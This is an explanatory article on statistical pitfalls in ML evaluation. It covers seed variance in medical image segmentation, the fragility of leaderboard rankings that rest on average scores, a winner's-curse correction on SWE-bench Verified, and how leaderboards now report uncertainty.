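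Easy segmentation tasks may explain why fewer segmentation papers had fragile leads. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) reports standard deviations of around 0.03 on tasks where scores vary little between images, but finds that harder tasks need more than 1,000 images for a precise estimate. If both methods had a standard deviation of 0.03 and a congruence of 0.67, about 18 images would be enough to support a lead of 0.01. A test set of 62 images can therefore be large enough for one task and far too small for another.

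### Training the same method again

The same method can produce a better or worse network depending on the random seed, a number that controls the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. Testing the winning network on more images therefore cannot show whether it came from a better method or a lucky training run.

Sanchez and colleagues added this variation to the standard error. If SE is the standard error from the test images, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations of each method's score between training runs, the new standard error is

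√(SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²)

They set both δ_A and δ_B to 0.01, based on published experiments in which the spread ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. In the example with 500 images, this raises the standard error from 0.022 to 0.026 and the probability of a false claim from 33% to only 35%.

The effect is much larger with large test sets. As the number of images grows, SE shrinks towards zero, but the total cannot fall below √(0.01² + 0.01²), or 0.014. However many images the researchers used, a claim that one method is better, based on a lead of 0.01 between single training runs, would still have a 24% probability of being false.

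Most of the figures for δ come from Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*. They took algorithms that had performed well in earlier studies and retrained each one seven or ten times on the same data. The algorithms were ensembles, which combine the predictions of 5 to 20 networks. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores, both for the ensembles and for the networks inside them:

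| Task | Score | Single networks | Ensembles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlining the pancreas | Dice | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Outlining the prostate | Dice | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Diagnosing prostate cancer | AUC | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Diagnosing pancreatic cancer | AUC | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Diagnosing malignant lung nodules | AUC | 0.012–0.024 | 0.005 |

Bosma and colleagues then compared the retrained ensembles on the three diagnostic tasks, using a common test that measures only the uncertainty from the test cases. They ran a one-sided test in each direction for each of 87 pairs. Although both ensembles in a pair came from the same method, 26 of the 174 tests (15%) had a p-value below 0.05. This means 30% of the pairs differed significantly in one direction or the other, where chance in the test cases alone would produce about 10%.

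Many of the retrained networks probably differed in true performance, so these results are false positives only if someone uses them to claim that one method is better.

In *Random effects during training*, Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg (2024) ran a similar experiment on three segmentation problems, training the same algorithm with 50 different seeds. On a held-out test set, the best seed significantly outperformed 0% to 76% of the other seeds, depending on the problem. With five-fold cross-validation, the range was 10% to 38%. Picking the best of 50 seeds selects for luck, so these figures are higher than they would be for two seeds picked at random. However, researchers who try many seeds and publish the best make the same selection.

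The limit of 0.014 is a rough estimate. Bosma and colleagues measured spread in AUC on the diagnostic tasks, while Sanchez and colleagues applied it to accuracy. The single networks also trained on different folds of the training data, so their spread includes the effect of the fold as well as the seed.

The estimate also counts some of the uncertainty twice, because the measured spread includes variation that is already part of SE. Two networks with the same true performance would still score differently on a few hundred test cases, because they fail on different ones. Judging by the 30% of pairs that differed significantly, a little over half of the variance between Bosma and colleagues' runs came from real differences in performance. Removing the rest would lower the limit from 0.014 to about 0.011, which still leaves an 18% probability of a false claim for a lead of 0.01. Sanchez and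 colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for large test sets, and call for larger experiments.

Seed variation matters when comparing training methods, but Bosma and colleagues note that it does not matter when choosing an already trained network for clinical use. A researcher who claims that a new training method is better should train each method several times and compare the averages. With a spread of 0.01 per run and a very large test set, six runs of each method are enough to support a lead of 0.01. Even if method A is better by 0.01 on average, however, a single run of A will beat a single run of B only about 76% of the time. More runs would make the estimate of A's average lead more precise but would not change that 76%.

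Some researchers now limit what they claim from single runs. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares ways of adapting large pretrained models to medical images. Its main comparison uses three seeds, and it reports no p-values for models trained with only one seed, because those would describe variation between images, not between runs. The main comparison has a milder form of the same problem. Its p-values come from each image's average score over the three seeds, which makes a lucky run less influential, but they still measure consistency across images.

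Bosma and colleagues instead recommend a permutation test on the scores from repeated runs. The researcher shuffles the runs between the two methods many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. In simulations with ten runs per method, this test had a false-positive rate of 4.7%, close to the intended 5%. But each of their five-network ensembles took about 180 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so training ten ensembles for each of two methods would take about 3,600 hours, or 150 days.

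## Ten public leaderboards ranked by average score

A public leaderboard ranks models by their results on a shared benchmark, and researchers often cite first place as proof that a model is "state of the art". Most leaderboards score every model on the same fixed test sets instead of using cross-validation, so overlapping folds don't distort the statistics. But they still follow the last step of the naïve average method, which is to average each model's scores over many tasks and choose the model with the highest average.

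In *Position*, YongKyung Oh examined what conclusions ranking models by average score can support. Oh used seven public leaderboards and split two of them, one by type of task and one by measure of error, to make ten cases. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models in eight cases and every pair among 14 models in the other two, 1,702 pairs in all. Of the seven leaderboards, only TabArena, the benchmark for tabular data, gets its scores from cross-validation.

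### Three checks on a lead

Let δ be model A's lead over model B on one task, so that δ is positive if A did better. If A has the better average over k tasks, Oh applies three checks to its lead:

| Check | How to calculate it | A fails if the result is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | Average of δ, divided by the standard deviation of δ across tasks | 0.2 or less |
| Win rate | Number of tasks where δ is positive, divided by k | 0.6 or less |
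| Breakdown point | Smallest number of tasks whose removal wipes out A's lead, divided by k | 0.2 or less |

We find the breakdown point by removing A's best task, then its second best, and so on until A is no longer ahead. Oh calls a comparison fragile if A fails at least one check.

Here is a made-up example with accuracies on five tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B | A's lead (δ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
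| 1 | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| 2 | 81 | 80 | +1 |
| 3 | 74 | 76 | −2 |
| 4 | 60 | 63 | −3 |
| 5 | 85 | 86 | −1 |
| Average | 78 | 75 | +3 |

The leads have a standard deviation of 9.6, so d is 3/9.6, or 0.31, and A passes the first check. But A fails the checks on win rate and breakdown point. It wins only two of the five tasks, a win rate of 0.4. Without task 1, B has the higher average, so the breakdown point is one in five, or 0.2.

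A smaller average lead can do better on all three measures. If A had led by 1, 2, 1, 0 and 1 points, its average lead would be only 1 point. But d would be 1.4, the win rate would be 0.8, and erasing the lead would require removing four tasks.

### How many leads failed

The table shows the percentage of pairs that failed each check. The last column shows how many pairs differed significantly under the Wilcoxon test, which Oh also ran.

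| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one | Wilcoxon p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM MMLU (exam questions for language models) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% | 75% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% | 9% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% | 64% |
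| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% | 44% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% | 38% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

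Over all ten cases, 52% of the pairs were fragile. Fragile pairs were most common near the top of the ranking, where scores are closest together. On MMLU, 53% of the pairs among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% of those among the top 60.

The two forecasting rows use the same data sets but different measures of error. Suppose model A is off by 2 on each of four forecasts, while model B is exactly right on three and off by 6 on the fourth. B has the lower average absolute error, 1.5 against 2. Squaring the errors before averaging reverses the ranking, with A at 4 and B at 9.

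Squaring also changes how much each data set counts. A data set whose errors are ten times as large as another's has ten times the influence on an average of absolute errors, but 100 times the influence on an average of squared errors. This makes it easier for one unusual data set to decide the ranking. In 45% of the pairs, the model with the better average squared error won on half the data sets or fewer, compared with 18% for absolute error.

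### When one data set decides the average

The regression row for TabArena looks odd because almost every pair passed the effect-size check, while about half failed each of the other two. This is probably because Oh averaged the raw errors across the 13 data sets, which measure error in different units. TabArena's own ranking avoids this problem by using Elo ratings. According to *Lost in Aggregation*, TabArena chose them because they give each data set equal influence and handle differences in scale.

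The original results in *TabArena* show what happens to a raw average. The table compares the errors of LightGBM and a neural network called RealMLP on six of the 13 data sets, using the tuned and combined version of each method:

| Data set | LightGBM's error | RealMLP's error | LightGBM's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miami house prices | 7,961 | 8,018 | 57 |
| Healthcare expenses | 4,512 | 4,535 | 23 |
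| Food delivery times | 7.374 | 7.414 | 0.040 |
| Airfoil noise | 1.451 | 1.109 | −0.342 |
| Used Fiat 500 prices | 729.4 | 726.6 | −2.8 |
| Diamond prices | 519.0 | 513.7 | −5.3 |
| Average over all 13 | 1,057.7 | 1,063.1 | 5.5 |

RealMLP has the lower error on ten of the 13 data sets, but LightGBM has the lower average error. RealMLP's error on airfoil noise is 24% lower than LightGBM's, which changes the average by less than 0.03. LightGBM's advantage on Miami house prices is only 0.7%, but it changes the average by more than 4. LightGBM still passes the effect-size check (d = 0.32) but fails the other two.

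A short calculation, which Oh's paper does not include, shows why the effect-size check misses this. Suppose A leads by D on one of k data sets, and the two models are practically level on the rest. The average lead is then D/k, and the variance of the leads is

[(D − D/k)² + (k − 1)(D/k)²]/(k − 1) = D²/k

The standard deviation is therefore D/√k, and

d = (D/k)/(D/√k) = 1/√k

D cancels out, so d is the same whether the lead on that one data set is small or large. With 13 data sets, d is 1/√13, or 0.277. Over the 190 regression pairs, Oh reports an average d of 0.28 with a standard deviation of only 0.04, as we would expect if a single data set determined the result of nearly every comparison.

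That data set is probably Miami house prices. Oh's figures imply that the leading models' errors total about 84,000 over the 13 data sets, but the errors in the TabArena paper total only about 14,000. If the paper printed the Miami errors at a tenth of their real size, that would roughly account for the difference, and LightGBM's d would be 0.28 too.

By the same calculation, a lead that comes entirely from one task passes the check whenever there are fewer than 25 tasks, since 1/√25 is 0.2. Five of the ten cases have fewer than 25 tasks. The win rate and the breakdown point are therefore more useful for detecting an outlier.

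The Open VLM averages probably also combine scores on different scales. Oh reports a gap of 1.92, or 1.05%, between the top two models, which implies an average score of about 180. The average could not exceed 100 if all the scores were percentages.

### How much the rates depend on the rules

Counting a pair as fragile when it fails any of three checks gives only a modestly higher rate than using one check, because the checks mostly catch the same pairs. The combined rate is at most about 11 percentage points above the highest single-check rate, and the two are equal for squared forecasting errors.

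This overlap is expected, because all three results would depend only on d if A's leads were normally distributed over many tasks. Passing would then require a d above 0.2 for the effect-size check, about 0.25 for the win-rate check, and about 0.35 for the breakdown check. Consistent with these thresholds, the breakdown check has the highest failure rate in eight of the ten cases.

The thresholds are conventions. Cohen proposed 0.2 as a small effect in the behavioural sciences, and the limit for the breakdown point comes from robust statistics, which studies methods whose results outliers do not easily distort. The win-rate threshold of 0.6 is more lenient than the 0.75 that an earlier paper on benchmarks recommended. Oh presents all three as ways to measure a problem, not as standards models must meet.

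Oh's paper also varies the thresholds but overstates the result. It reports that fragility stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards under the most lenient threshold tested. This can't be right, because four of the ten are already below 50% under the normal thresholds, and a more lenient threshold can only lower the rates.

The paper's appendix gives the correct range. When a model needs to win more than half the tasks, rather than more than 60%, the rates run from 35% to 75%, and five of the ten cases are below 50%. The share of all pairs that are fragile falls from 52% to 49%. Whether more than half of the comparisons are fragile therefore depends on the threshold, but a large share are fragile at both thresholds.

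### Why more tasks did not help

An obvious remedy for an unstable average is to add tasks. Oh tested this by recalculating the MMLU results with only some of the 57 subjects:

| Subjects | Failed effect size | Failed win rate | Failed breakdown point | Failed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 9% | 30% | 14% | 30% |
| 27 | 20% | 34% | 31% | 41% |
| 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |

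Oh describes the rates as stable, although the first and third checks failed more than twice as often with 57 subjects as with seven. Oh concludes that the fragility comes from real differences between subjects, not from having too few subjects.

A simpler reason why adding tasks doesn't help is that the three checks describe how a lead is spread over the tasks, not how certain it is. If A's true win rate over all possible tasks is 55%, testing on more tasks will estimate that 55% more precisely but won't raise it to 60%. The same is true of d. The evidence that the lead is real does grow with the number of tasks, because the t-statistic is d × √k. A d of 0.2 gives t = 0.5 with seven tasks, 1.5 with 57 and 2 with 100.

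The checks are also easier to pass by luck when there are few tasks. If two models were equally good and the differences between their scores were independent and normal, the one that was ahead would pass the effect-size check about 62% of the time with seven tasks, but about 14% with 57. The breakdown check is also less strict with few tasks, since a model with seven tasks fails only if removing one wipes out its lead, while a model with 57 fails if removing 11 does.

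Fragility rates are therefore hard to compare between leaderboards of different sizes, and passing all three checks doesn't show that a lead is real. On the speech-recognition leaderboard, which has eight data sets, 54% of the pairs passed every check but only 9% differed significantly. On MMLU, at least 14% of the pairs were fragile even though the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference. Researchers need both the significance test, to judge whether chance could explain a lead, and the checks, to judge how widely the advantage holds.

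### Are the tasks a sample?

A significance test across tasks treats them as a random sample from some population, but nobody drew MMLU's 57 subjects at random from a list of all subjects. If we care only about how models do on those 57, the uncertainty comes from which questions the benchmark includes on each subject, not from differences between subjects. If we want to know how models will do on other subjects, the 57 have to be reasonably representative of them.

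The tasks also have to provide separate evidence, but the 72 forecasting tasks come from only 18 data sets, because Oh counts each data set once for every forecast length. Two models' results on the same data set are likely to differ in a similar way at each length, so the Wilcoxon test probably finds too many significant differences.

Oh argues that most benchmarks have this problem because their tasks share sources and designs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlations are this high partly because strong models beat weak ones on almost every benchmark. A comparison of two leading models depends on whether the small differences between them are also similar from task to task, which these correlations don't measure.

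Small sets of independent tasks produce different winners by chance, just as small samples of voters produce different poll results. Oh therefore goes too far in arguing that if tasks were truly independent, the overall ranking would stay the same whichever subset of them we examined. A ranking that changes between subsets shows that the lead is small compared with the variation between tasks, but not that the tasks are dependent.

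### When the highest average is enough

Someone choosing one model may not need any of these checks. If the candidates cost the same, the future work resembles the benchmark, each type of task will come up equally often, and a point is worth the same on every task, the average estimates the performance the user will get. The model with the highest average is then the sensible choice, unless the user has other information about the candidates.

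In the five-task example, A would give 78 correct answers per 100 and B would give 75, even though B is better at three of the five tasks. A is the better choice for this user despite its lower win rate, because its large advantage on task 1 outweighs B's small advantages on other tasks. The difference doesn't have to be statistically significant, since the user has to pick one of the models anyway.

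Oh accepts that averages help people find good models and that engineers with deadlines can't run a full analysis each time, but objects to using the same average to claim superiority. Oh gives the example of someone who chooses a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score and gets a model that is weak at chemistry. If authors mean only that a model has the best average, Oh wants them to write that it "ranks first on this benchmark" or has the lowest average error, and to report its win rate and effect size.

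The chemistry tutor example doesn't refute the defence of averaging, because tutoring chemistry doesn't resemble the whole benchmark. The buyer should give chemistry questions more weight, even though relying on fewer questions will make the scores noisier. But a leaderboard's readers have many different uses in mind, and a single average hides the information they need to choose their own weights.

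Cost is another reason to consider agents ranked below first place. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that build 3D games, reports that one agent scored 71.19, 1.30 points below the leader, at an estimated cost of $7.99 per task, compared with $24.88 for the leader. The leader came first in only 32% of 100,000 simulated versions of the benchmark. Many users would reasonably choose the cheaper agent.

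The winner's score is also likely to be too high, for the same reason as in the drug screen. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this excess for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. The method works like this:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
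2. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on this smaller set.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the results.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because scores on 268 tasks vary more than scores on 500.

The estimated excess was 0.9 percentage points, and subtracting it lowers the leaders' scores to 78.3%. The record on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks of each of their benchmarks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

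The same simulated rankings put 13 models in a leading group that can't be reliably ordered from the data. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the rankings and the third model in 26%. These figures may overstate the uncertainty somewhat, because the rankings used 268 tasks rather than 500, which makes small true differences harder to detect. The method also assumes that the tasks are independent random draws, although the researchers report that other ways of resampling the SWE-bench tasks gave broadly similar corrections.

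Adding tasks does help with this problem. The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so about 2,000 similar tasks would halve it.

### What leaderboards publish in late 2026

Several leaderboards and indices now publish more than an average:

| Leaderboard or index | How it combines results | Uncertainty or consistency reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabArena | Elo ratings | 95% intervals |
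| Chatbot Arena (human votes on chatbots) | Ratings from pairwise votes | Confidence intervals |
| fev-bench (forecasting) | Average win rate | Intervals for win rates |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Statistical model of ability and difficulty | Low and high estimates |
| UnityBench-Mini3D | Average score | How often the leader stays first |

TabArena calculates its intervals by resampling the data sets 200 times, according to *TabPFN-3*. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) notes that many of these intervals overlap. It also gives an interval for each model's rank, and finds that RealMLP and CatBoost have the same one overall. But RealMLP's rank is more certain on regression tasks and CatBoost's is more certain on tasks with several classes, so models with the same overall interval can still differ in ways that matter to a user.

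Intervals can measure different things. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports Elo ratings from several benchmarks of tabular data. One benchmark's interval measures only how much the ratings change when the data sets enter the calculation in a different order. The interval could be very narrow even if a new collection of data sets would produce a different winner.

Average win rates have a limitation too. *fev-bench* (2025) proves that a model's average win rate against all the others is its average rank in another form. With M models,

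average win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1)

A model with an average rank of 3 out of 11 therefore has an average win rate of 80%. So average win rates have the same defect as average ranks, which is that the gap between two models can depend on which others are on the leaderboard. Oh's win rate doesn't have this problem, because it compares only two models at a time.

Ranking by average win rate makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measured how many data sets a developer would have to target to change a model's position. The average win rate typically required targeting more data sets than the other ranking rules the paper compared. A developer whose model is already near the top may still need to target only a few.

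The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together instead of averaging raw scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the statistical model it uses, which is borrowed from educational testing and can compare AI models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a low and a high estimate next to each score. Its indices for particular fields, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, have intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled results.

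Composite averages remain in use. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine evaluations into one Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25%. Those weights suit someone whose work is split in about the same proportions.
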